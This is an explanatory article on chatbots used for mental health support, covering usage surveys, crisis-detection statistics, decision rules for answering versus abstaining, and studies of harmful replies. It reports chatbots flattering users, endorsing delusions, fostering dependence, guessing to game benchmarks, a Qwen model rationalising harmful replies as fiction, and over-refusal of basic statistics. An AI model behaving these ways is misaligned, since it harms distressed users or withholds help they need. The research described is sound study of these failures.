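# Language models in mental health support: when not answering is better than answering wrongly

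## How language models came to be used for mental health support

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A chatbot built on such a model can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing number of people have used these chatbots to talk about low mood, panic, failing relationships and thoughts of suicide, although most of the companies that run them intended them for other uses.

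Two main kinds of system serve these people. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes questions on any subject, from tax to grief. A purpose-built app, such as Woebot or Wysa, is a chatbot that a company designs and offers for mental health support. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes general-purpose chatbots as the default for many people in crisis because they are the ones most people already have. The primer uses the term "off-label" for this use, by analogy with prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose.

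The two kinds overlap. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship or role-play, but their users confide much the same things in them. An outside firm can also rent a general model, add its own instructions and sell the result as a wellness coach. The deployer, meaning the company or institution that offers a model to users and sets its rules, is therefore not always the company that trained it.

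Chatbots reached this field long before language models did. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions. The mental health apps of the 2010s were far more elaborate, but most still relied on lines that people had written in advance. The software chose the next line based on the user's selection from a menu or by sorting the user's typed message into a category. Such an app can pick the wrong line, sometimes badly, but it cannot produce a sentence that nobody has approved. If the script doesn't cover a message, the app replies with a stock phrase.

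A generative model composes each reply anew, which makes it much more engaging to talk to than a scripted app, but nobody checks the reply before the user reads it. The model can respond fluently to nearly any message, whether or not the content is sound. Scripted apps stayed silent on unfamiliar subjects by default, but someone has to decide when a generative system should hold back, and then build that in.

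### Who uses them, and why

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and asked those who had used AI for health advice why they had done so. Speed was the most common reason, with 65% calling quick and immediate advice a major reason. In addition, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% could not afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 29% could not afford a provider and 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These answers cover physical and mental health together, so they are only a rough guide to why people in distress use AI. For mental health alone, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI, compared with 14% of insured adults. This is consistent with chatbots filling a gap in care, but uninsured Americans are also younger, and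 younger people use AI more in general.

Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Cost, stigma and a shortage of clinicians all contribute. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reported a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help make up for the shortage if their advice is sound.

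Privacy can be a reason to avoid chatbots or to use them. In KFF's poll, 77% of the public worried about what happens to medical information given to AI tools. But many people care more about privacy from those around them, or from institutions. Some hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear being taken to hospital against their will, and a chatbot cannot detain them.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support vary with the pollster and the question. In KFF's poll, 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, as had 28% of those under 30. Pew Research Center's figures for emotional support, a narrower category, are lower, at one in ten adults (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026) and one in five adults under 30 (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). RAND's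 *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) is the best US source on teenagers and young adults. In a national survey in November 2025, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had gone to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

Other numbers lie well outside this range. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* puts use at 53.6%, based on a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University that counted help with managing stress. Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for mental health support. The gap between England and the United States may be partly real, but some of it surely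 comes from wording, since many teenagers who would say they ask ChatGPT about a bad day would not call it mental health support. A reasonable estimate for American adults is between one in ten and one in six, with the young well above that.

More important for safety, use seems to rise with distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for mental health support, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that researchers at the University of Bath also found greater use among students with the lowest well-being. People who seek this support are therefore likely to be more distressed than the average user, and deployers need to plan for them.

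It is less clear whether people use chatbots alongside other help or as their only help. Nearly all the English students who used one also had support from friends, family or services, and around two-thirds still wanted more. In the United States, 63% of RAND's young users had told nobody that they used a chatbot. Only 42% of the adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a professional, though this figure is based on 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

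In RAND's survey, 92% of users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warned that chatbots tend to flatter people, and controlled trials are a better test of benefit than user satisfaction. The wider public is more doubtful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help and a third are not sure.

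### Counting the people at risk

Surveys of this kind provide little information about emergencies, for which the main public source is OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and little sleep). It also estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so these percentages can't be added to get a total.

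These shares are tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into about 1.2 million people a week with explicit suicidal signs and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, but the number of ChatGPT users has grown. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, from December 2026, reports 1.2 billion a week and notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. If the old shares still held, they would represent 1.8 million and 840,000 people. There is no strong reason to think they do, since the users and the model have both changed, and OpenAI warned in its post that later measurements might not be comparable.

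Much of the uncertainty comes from the method. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what sensitive conversations look like, and uses automated detection to find matching conversations in its traffic. Any such detector involves a trade-off between recall, the fraction of real cases that it catches, and precision, the fraction of its flags that are real. This trade-off is severe when the events are rare. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are expressing suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will flag 1,350 real cases and 9,985 false ones. Counting flags would then give a prevalence of 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everybody else, the estimate would be about 0.23%, still about one and a half times the true figure.

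Those error rates are invented for illustration. OpenAI's post does not include either rate for its own detector, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.15% estimate is too high or too low, or by how much. The estimate could also be too low because it covers only explicit signs, and people often hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, randomly sampled about 4.46 million Claude conversations and classified them with Claude's help. In earlier pilot studies, staff had labelled chats by hand and revised their definitions until their labels matched the model's more than 80% of the time. The results are shares of conversations, not of people. That level of agreement is adequate for common topics but rather low for very rare ones, which are the ones that matter here.

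### What a system can reply

Suppose a person writes to a chatbot late at night. They stopped taking their antidepressant four days ago, have hardly slept, think everyone would be better off without them, and want to know whether they can stay off the pills. The message contains an ordinary medical question and a warning sign, because clinicians treat the feeling of being a burden as an implicit marker of suicidal thinking. The chatbot can respond in roughly seven ways.

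| Reply | What the person gets |
| --- | --- |
| Full answer | An explanation that stopping suddenly can itself disturb sleep and mood, advice to call the prescriber before doing anything further, and a direct response to the remark about being better off gone |
| Cautious answer | The general facts about stopping suddenly, with a warning that the right step depends on the drug and the dose |
| Clarifying question | A question before any advice, such as whether they are thinking of ending their life |
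| Abstention | A statement that the system cannot tell whether staying off this drug is safe for them |
| Refusal | A statement that the system does not discuss medication or suicide |
| Referral | The number of a crisis line (988 in the United States, by call or text), or a prompt to contact a doctor |
| Escalation | A human who joins the conversation, or an alert to one |

Real replies mix these types. A referral can go with any of the others, and a good full answer to this message would include one. Professionals would not all choose the same row either. When OpenAI had clinicians rate model replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

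Companies handle conversations with users who may be in crisis differently. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, in early 2026 ChatGPT offered calming exercises along with crisis lines, while Google's published approach for Gemini was to redirect users whose messages looked high-risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and triggers a banner. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the user may see helplines or a digital safety plan, which is a short personal plan for getting through a crisis.

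Escalation is the rarest option. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm conversations to the police or directly to a human helper. OpenAI has since said that its safeguards steer users towards "trusted human contacts" (PBS News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). It also has a system for alerting parents of teenagers, but the system has sometimes failed, according to a report covered in Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

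Abstention and refusal are easy to confuse, and researchers often use one name for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the technical literature by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and traces it to three sources: the question may be unanswerable as it stands, the model may lack confidence in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety. In its scheme, each source gets a score between 0 and 1. The system withholds the answer entirely if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses a rule.

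In mental health, the third source is worth separating from the others. Abstention, in the narrower sense, means withholding a substantive answer because the system is not sure enough that it would be right. For example, someone asks whether the numbness they have felt since spring is depression or a side effect of their medicine, and the system replies that it cannot tell. Refusal means declining because answering could do harm, according to a rule or a safety judgement. A system that declines to give instructions for suicide is refusing, however well it could have answered.

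Abstention and refusal call for different remedies. More information from the user, or another round of checking, might turn an abstention into a useful answer, but neither should lead a model to give the instructions it refused to provide. A model can also refuse because it has misread the request. In a 2025 RAND study of 30 questions about suicide, described in an Associated Press story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions. Gemini also tended to decline requests for basic statistics, and the lead author thought Google might have "gone overboard".

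Users often can't tell whether a model has withheld an answer because of uncertainty or because of a rule. "I can't help with that, please talk to a professional" could reflect either, and deployers seldom explain which. Much of this withholding is probably rule-based refusal. In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that Claude resisted a request in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, typically for safety reasons.

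A deployer can adjust how often the system answers and how much it spends on each reply. This inference cost includes computing, money and waiting time. Spending more might mean letting the model reason for longer before it writes, or having a second model check the draft. At 1.2 million people a week, a fault in one conversation out of a hundred affects 12,000 of them, whether the fault is bad advice or a refusal to help. When is it better to answer less often and spend more on each answer?

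## The calculation behind answering or abstaining

Engineers worked out the basic rule for when to answer and when to abstain in the 1950s, for machines that read the numerals on bank cheques. If a digit was smudged, the machine could guess or set the cheque aside for a clerk. A misread amount usually costs more than the clerk's time. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) assigned a loss to every outcome and derived the choice with the lowest expected loss. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that can answer or abstain.

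Suppose that a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs H and an abstention costs A, and that p is the chance that the answer is wrong. Answering then costs p × H on average. Abstaining costs A, however good the answer would have been. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when p × H ≤ A, or in other words when

p ≤ A/H.

Suppose a wrong answer causes harm H = 100 and not answering causes harm A. If A = 1, the system should answer only when the chance of error is at most 1%. If A = 20, it should answer when that chance is at most 20%. The harm of a wrong answer is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine how often a system should abstain. The case for frequent abstention requires a high H and a low A, but a crisis tends to raise both. If an emergency makes both harms ten times worse, the threshold does not change.

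Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a more general formula, in which a correct answer can also carry a loss. The threshold is how much worse abstaining is than answering correctly, divided by how much worse answering wrongly is than answering correctly. This means that A includes any damage from the abstention itself and the good that a correct answer would have done, even if abstaining leaves the person no worse off than before.

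### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) define selective risk slightly more broadly, as the average loss on the answered requests, which allows some errors to count more than others.

A system that can rank its draft answers by their chance of being wrong can set a cut-off for which ones to give. A stricter cut-off lowers the error rate but leaves more requests unanswered. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the draft answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong for 400 requests, 5% for 300, 15% for 200, and 50% for the last 100. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 100.

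| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total loss if A = 1 | Total loss if A = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 800 | 12,200 |
| 70% | 17 | 2.4% | 2,000 | 7,700 |
| 90% | 47 | 5.2% | 4,800 | 6,700 |
| 100% | 97 | 9.7% | 9,700 | 9,700 |

If the penalty for abstaining is low, the best policy is to answer only the safest 400. If the penalty is 20, the best policy is to answer 900, and answering nothing is about twice as bad as answering everything. In this second case, the threshold is 20% but the selective risk is only 5.2%, because the threshold applies to the riskiest answer the system still gives, and most of its answers are much safer.

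Abstaining also discards correct answers, and the number lost for each error avoided rises as the system abstains more. Cutting coverage from 90% to 70% avoids 30 errors and discards 170 correct answers, or about six for each error avoided. Cutting it further to 40% avoids 15 more errors and discards another 285 correct answers, or 19 for each error avoided. Chow proved that, at any point on the best possible curve, the threshold equals the number of errors that one more abstention avoids. So at a 1% threshold, the next hundred abstentions avoid one error and discard 99 correct answers.

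A system that never errs is at the far end of the curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that guaranteeing zero errors can require a system to abstain on every case, even when a perfect rule exists and the system only has to learn it from examples.

Some designers would rather not assign a value to harm. The method in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lets the user set a tolerable error rate, and the system then rejects as many cases as it must to meet it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* compares this approach with Chow's and with the reverse approach, which fixes coverage and minimises risk. A cap on risk is easier to explain to a regulator than a value for H, but it still implies a judgement about harm. A deployer who caps risk at 2.5% in the example above will answer the requests with a 5% chance of error and withhold answers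 to those with a 15% chance. That policy is right only if an abstention is between 5% and 15% as bad as a wrong answer.

Better methods for separating right answers from wrong ones can let a model answer more questions with a lower error rate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to trivia questions to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, however, the same component scored worse than a system that never answers, so a cut-off tuned on one population may not work for another.

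### More choices, and what a check is worth

A chatbot has more options than answering and abstaining, and some errors are worse than others. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for unequal errors, because misreading a four as a nine does more damage than misreading it as an asterisk. The general rule is to list the possible states of the world, give each action a loss in each state, weight the losses by the chance of each state, and pick the action with the smallest total. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the idea to scientific claims, with separate losses for endorsing a false claim, rejecting a true one and abstaining.

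Here is a version for a user who may or may not be in danger, with invented losses.

| Action | Loss if the user is not in danger | Loss if the user is in danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer as usual | 0 | 100 |
| Answer, and ask directly about suicide | 1 | 30 |
| Alert a human | 20 | 10 |

With these numbers, answering as usual is best when the chance of danger is below about 1.4%, asking is best between 1.4% and 49%, and alerting a human is best above 49%. Without the option to ask, the system should answer as usual until the chance of danger reaches 18%. An intermediate action like asking therefore lets the system respond to weak evidence without imposing much on people who are fine.

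The stakes also vary from one request to the next. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for error, L. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses a fixed 2. In the notation used here, H is L + 1 and A is 3. The model should therefore answer a question with L = 29 only if it is at least 90% sure, but should always answer one with L = 2.

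Among 20 models tested on these questions, the more accurate model often made worse decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions that had no good answer, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and scored slightly lower overall. Letting models reason for longer had a similar effect, as all four models in that test got more questions right but also answered more that they should have declined.

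The system can instead use extra computing to check the draft. Let c be the computing the check uses, measured in the same units as the loss. The system should run the check when it reduces the expected loss by more than c, which is possible only if the result might change what the system does.

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of H = 100, abstaining causes a loss of A = 20, and the probability that a draft is wrong is p = 10%. Answering has an expected loss of 10, which is less than 20, so the system should answer. Suppose the system also has a check that catches 80% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it flags 80 wrong and 90 sound ones. A flagged draft is wrong 47% of the time, so releasing it has an expected loss of 47, and the system abstains on all 170. It releases the other 830, of which 20 are wrong. The average loss falls from 10 to 5.4,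 so the check is worth running if running it adds a loss of less than 4.6 per draft.

With A = 1, the same check is worthless. The system should already abstain at p = 10%, and it should still abstain if the draft passes, because the remaining 2.4% chance of error is above the 1% threshold. The check is also worthless with A = 20 if p is only 0.1%, because even a flagged draft is almost certainly sound. Checks are most valuable near the threshold. With A = 20 and p = 20%, this one saves 11.2. Deployers who spend the same extra computing on every message therefore spend too much on messages far from the threshold.

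The cost c includes waiting time as well as computing. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares systems on the sum of the computing bill, the waiting time multiplied by a price per second, and the prices assigned to an error and an abstention. For someone in a panic at night, waiting may be the largest item in that sum after an error.

### Why models guess

Language models do not follow Chow's rule by default. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong answer and an abstention therefore score the same, so A/H is 1 and any guess is at least as good as abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.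 Since developers want high scores, they end up with models that guess rather than abstain. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected gain from answering is q points and its expected loss is (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points. These are equal when q = t, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

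*Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that this is Chow's rule on a different scale, with A/H equal to 1 − t, where t is the threshold. If H = 100 and A = 1, the threshold is 99% and the penalty is 99 points. If A rises to 20, the threshold falls to 80% and the penalty to 4 points. Tests that don't penalize wrong answers are a poor guide to either case.

Writing the threshold into a model's instructions does not ensure that the model applies it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models and found that they responded to the mention of abstaining but not to the number. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than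 one percentage point.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a later experiment by Kalai's group in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that never answers. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is weighing risks. To find out, a deployer has to change the threshold and see whether the system's decisions change.

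### When few users are at risk

The earlier example of a detector for suicidal intent also shows how strongly a system should respond to a flag. Among a million users, the detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 who are at risk and 9,985 users who are not, so about 12% of its flags are correct.

This detector is reasonably good, since a flag raises the chance that a user is at risk nearly eightyfold, from 0.15% to 12%. But there are more than seven false flags for each correct one, so a response makes sense only if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it burdens a person who is not. Showing a helpline number probably meets that condition. Ending the conversation or sending the police would seriously burden almost 10,000 people to reach 1,350, and some of those 10,000 would learn not to confide in anyone.

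With a 12% chance of danger, the table of actions above gives an expected loss of about 12 for answering as usual, 4.5 for asking about suicide and 19 for alerting a human. Asking is clearly the best of the three, and the person's reply also serves as a second check. If that check had the same error rates as the detector, and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would leave 1,215 correct flags and about 100 false ones. With 92% of flags correct, a much stronger response could be reasonable.

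That figure is optimistic, because two models that read the same message will tend to misread it in the same way, and a person who is asked may deny being at risk. The second check misses another 135 people who are at risk. But it runs on only about 1% of users, so a deployer can spend perhaps a hundred times as much per person on it as on the first screening.

The other way to make half of all flags correct is to use a stricter detector. If it still caught 90% of the people at risk, it could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of everybody else, instead of 1%, a sevenfold reduction in false alarms.

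### Where the rule runs into trouble

Chow's derivation assumes the probabilities are known. If the estimates of p contain errors, a single threshold is no longer optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* reports better results on remote-sensing images from several sensors with a separate threshold for each class. Adjusting a model's confidence so that it is right on average does not fully solve the problem, because confidence that is right on average can still rank the answers in the wrong order (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

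A deeper objection is that nobody can put a number on a death. One reply is that Chow's rule requires only the ratio of A to H, and any abstention policy implies some ratio, even if nobody has written it down. This does not fully answer the objection, because a deployer can have a policy without a good reason for the ratio behind it. Kalai and colleagues call penalties that match real-world harm "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

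Lei and colleagues attached such penalties by having language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where failure would matter most and least. These comparisons are a reasonable way to establish which failures are worse, but they are much less convincing on how many times worse. The threshold depends on that ratio, which in turn depends partly on the formula that turns rankings into penalties.

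Setting H to infinity does not help, because the threshold drops to zero and p is never exactly zero, so the system can never answer. If declining can also end in a death, then A is infinite too and the rule gives no guidance. It is more useful to compare how often answering leads to a death with how often declining does. This avoids assigning a value to a life, although both frequencies are very hard to measure.

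The calculation does not apply to refusals, because it treats a correct answer as harmless. When someone asks for instructions for suicide, a correct answer is harmful.

A more practical difficulty is that rare catastrophes are easy to miss in testing. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers do 1 unit of harm each and the other does 100,000. The average harm, H, is about 101. A team that reviews 200 wrong answers has an 82% chance of missing the most harmful one, and will then conclude that H is 1 and set the threshold a hundred times too high. Clean test results also don't rule out rare errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports no breaches of its error limit in 500 trials, but notes that a true rate of about 0.6% would be consistent with that result. If a chatbot gets through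 500 test conversations about suicide without a serious fault, its true fault rate could likewise be 0.6%, which would mean nine serious faults among the 1,500 people at risk in the example above. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

The rule also applies to one reply at a time. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of a serious fault, each passes a 1% threshold, but over 100 replies the chance of at least one serious fault is 39%, assuming that faults are independent. They usually aren't, because each reply builds on earlier ones and an early misjudgement can affect the rest. The harm from abstaining also changes during the conversation. A first "I'm not sure" may do very little harm, but the person may give up at the third. In principle, a designer could handle this by assigning losses to whole conversations and choosing each reply for its effect on the outcome,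 but that requires knowing how people respond over weeks, and there is little data on this.

Finally, whoever sets the threshold seldom bears the losses. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* defines the price of an error as the amount the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid it. Suppose that for a user H is 100 and A is 20, so the right threshold is 20%. The company may face lawsuits and bad press worth 50 when an answer goes wrong, but lose only 0.5 when a user leaves without help. Its threshold is then 1%, so it will withhold every answer with a chance of error between 1% and 20%, even though the user would have been better off getting those answers. A company that earns money from time spent in conversation and does not expect to be sued has the opposite incentive and will answer too often. Rabanser also shows that a dishonest operator can make a model appear uncertain about selected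 people in order to deny them service.

Losses also fall unevenly among users. Salem and colleagues tested a single cut-off that kept the average error rate on multiple-choice questions within a limit. After a moderate shift in the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate for particular groups of questions exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate cut-off for each group prevented this on one benchmark for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. If the groups were made up of people instead of questions, those for whom the model is least accurate would get fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall.

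## What a wrong answer can do

The value of 100 for H, the loss from a wrong answer, was a placeholder. Finding a real value is much harder for a chatbot than for a machine that reads cheques, because a chatbot can be wrong in several different ways and the same sentence can help one person and harm another. Some errors, such as encouraging a suicide, are grave every time, while others do almost no harm once but a lot when repeated over months of nightly conversations.

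### The main kinds of harmful reply

The most obvious failure is to miss an emergency. A person hints at suicide, and the chatbot answers only the literal question. The reply may contain nothing false. The harm is that nobody asks about the hint or gets the person to someone who could keep them safe.

In 2025, Scienceline reported on a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them built for mental health care, in which the purpose-built ones fell short when users showed suicidal behaviour. More recently, the company Mpathic asked 50 licensed clinicians to design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six models on them. The models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle cues, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic's companion test on eating disorders included cues that resemble ordinary talk of dieting, discipline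 or fitness. However, Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for medical questions, triggered its crisis alerts inconsistently even when users described specific plans.

A chatbot that gives false reassurance does respond to the worry, often warmly. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might have an intrusive thought about contamination and ask whether they are safe. The chatbot says yes, and the person feels better for a while, but the relief makes them more likely to ask again. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one example of a wider pattern, in which a reply that would be kind to most people strengthens the mechanism that keeps a particular person ill. In its example for depression, the chatbot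 treats withdrawing from other people as understandable, and the person feels "seen" and withdraws further.

The calculation handles this kind of error poorly. Every answer to the person with OCD may be factually correct, so a system that checks its drafts against medical facts would estimate p, the chance of being wrong, at close to zero.

It is also hard to say when reassurance becomes an error. In the peer review of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the published version of the study, one referee pointed out that good therapy for psychosis relies on normalising people's experiences. Some people who have had an episode grow so watchful for signs of another that the anxiety can raise the risk of relapse. Telling such a person that one bad night is nothing unusual could be the right response. The referee added that most friends would reassure someone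 with OCD too, because they don't know how the disorder works. The researchers agreed that reassurance and validation can be therapeutic, but replied that a product used by millions at all hours should meet a higher standard than an untrained friend.

Wrong clinical information is the error most like a misread cheque, because a doctor can judge whether it is right. The best figures on it come from general medicine. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study led by Rachel Draelos, in which 16 physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic and 5% as unsafe. Llama had the most problematic answers, at 43.2%, and 13.5% of GPT-4o's were unsafe. Those models are now old and the questions did not cover psychiatry, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would answer questions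 about antidepressants. The gap between Claude's two figures is more informative. Fewer than a quarter of its problematic answers were unsafe, so an average value of H mixes many answers that would do little harm with a few that could do a great deal. An answer that confidently approved of someone's decision to stop taking a psychiatric drug would be one of those few.

Agreement is especially harmful when a user has delusional beliefs. For example, a user might think the neighbours are watching the house, and the chatbot treats this as plausible. The user feels understood and offers a more elaborate theory, the chatbot agrees again, and the user becomes more convinced. Similarly, a user in a manic episode might describe exciting plans that leave no time for sleep, and then sleep even less after the chatbot responds with enthusiasm. A friend would probably become alarmed at some point, or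 tire of the conversation.

A chatbot can also do harm by doing a task well. Someone might ask for a short story whose narrator resembles them and dies at the end, or for help wording a farewell letter. Novelists and people with terminal illnesses also make such requests, so the words alone don't settle what the chatbot should do. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows part of how this goes wrong, using the reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen models display before a reply. In that text, one Qwen model frequently justified harmful replies as permissible because the conversation was creative writing, metaphor or role play. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

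Dependence is the slowest of these harms to develop. For example, a user who fears abandonment asks whether the chatbot really cares, and it answers with strong affection or hints that their bond is special. The user then relies on it more and asks more often. No single reply looks dangerous, but the user stops calling friends and no longer tells anyone else about some problems, and none of this shows up in the conversation.

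### How harm builds up

Most of these harms develop over more than one reply, but until recently most tests covered only one. SIM-VAIL, a test that Weilnhammer and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, covers whole conversations. One language model plays a troubled user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores each exchange. Each of the 30 user profiles combines one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD, or insecure attachment, which is a strong fear of abandonment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting approval for something risky. Each of nine chatbots talked to each profile three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns (one message and one reply per turn).

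The scoring model rated the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including enabling self-harm, playing along with delusions, giving bad medical advice and expressing stigma. The researchers barred the simulated users from asking for step-by-step instructions for self-harm or violence, so the failures occurred in conversations that a filter for forbidden requests would have let through.

Concern was highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. It rose as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. In 518 of the 810 conversations, the chatbot gave a reply that scored at least 7 for concern before the final turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only two of its 90 conversations, while the other eight models did so in 516 of 720, or 72%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones were safer than the older ones, except in xAI's Grok family, so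 these rates are now out of date.

An experiment on how one bad reply affects the next has held up better. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation with a safer one, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with a continuation that kept the original reply. With the safer reply, the chatbot's concern score was 0.68 points lower at the next turn and still 0.42 points lower at the fifth. Over all five turns, the difference adds up to about 3 points, on top of the score of the bad reply itself. At least in simulation, then, a wrong answer makes later replies worse, so a value of H that covers only one reply is too low.

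The simulated user is the weak point of this design. It was instructed to keep pushing towards its aim, so part of the rise over ten turns may reflect that pressure. Ten turns is also far shorter than the worst real cases, in which some people exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues avoided both problems by using real conversations. Eighteen people who said chatbots had harmed them, for example through delusions, gave the researchers their chat logs, a total of 391,562 messages. The team picked 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, each showing at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of the behaviours are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic interest, but the list also includes discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. The test, DelusionEval, replays each excerpt to a newer model, which writes its own reply to each user message in turn.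 A judge model checks each reply for the behaviour. The next test returns to the original log and leaves the new reply out, so the user's messages are real but never respond to the model being tested.

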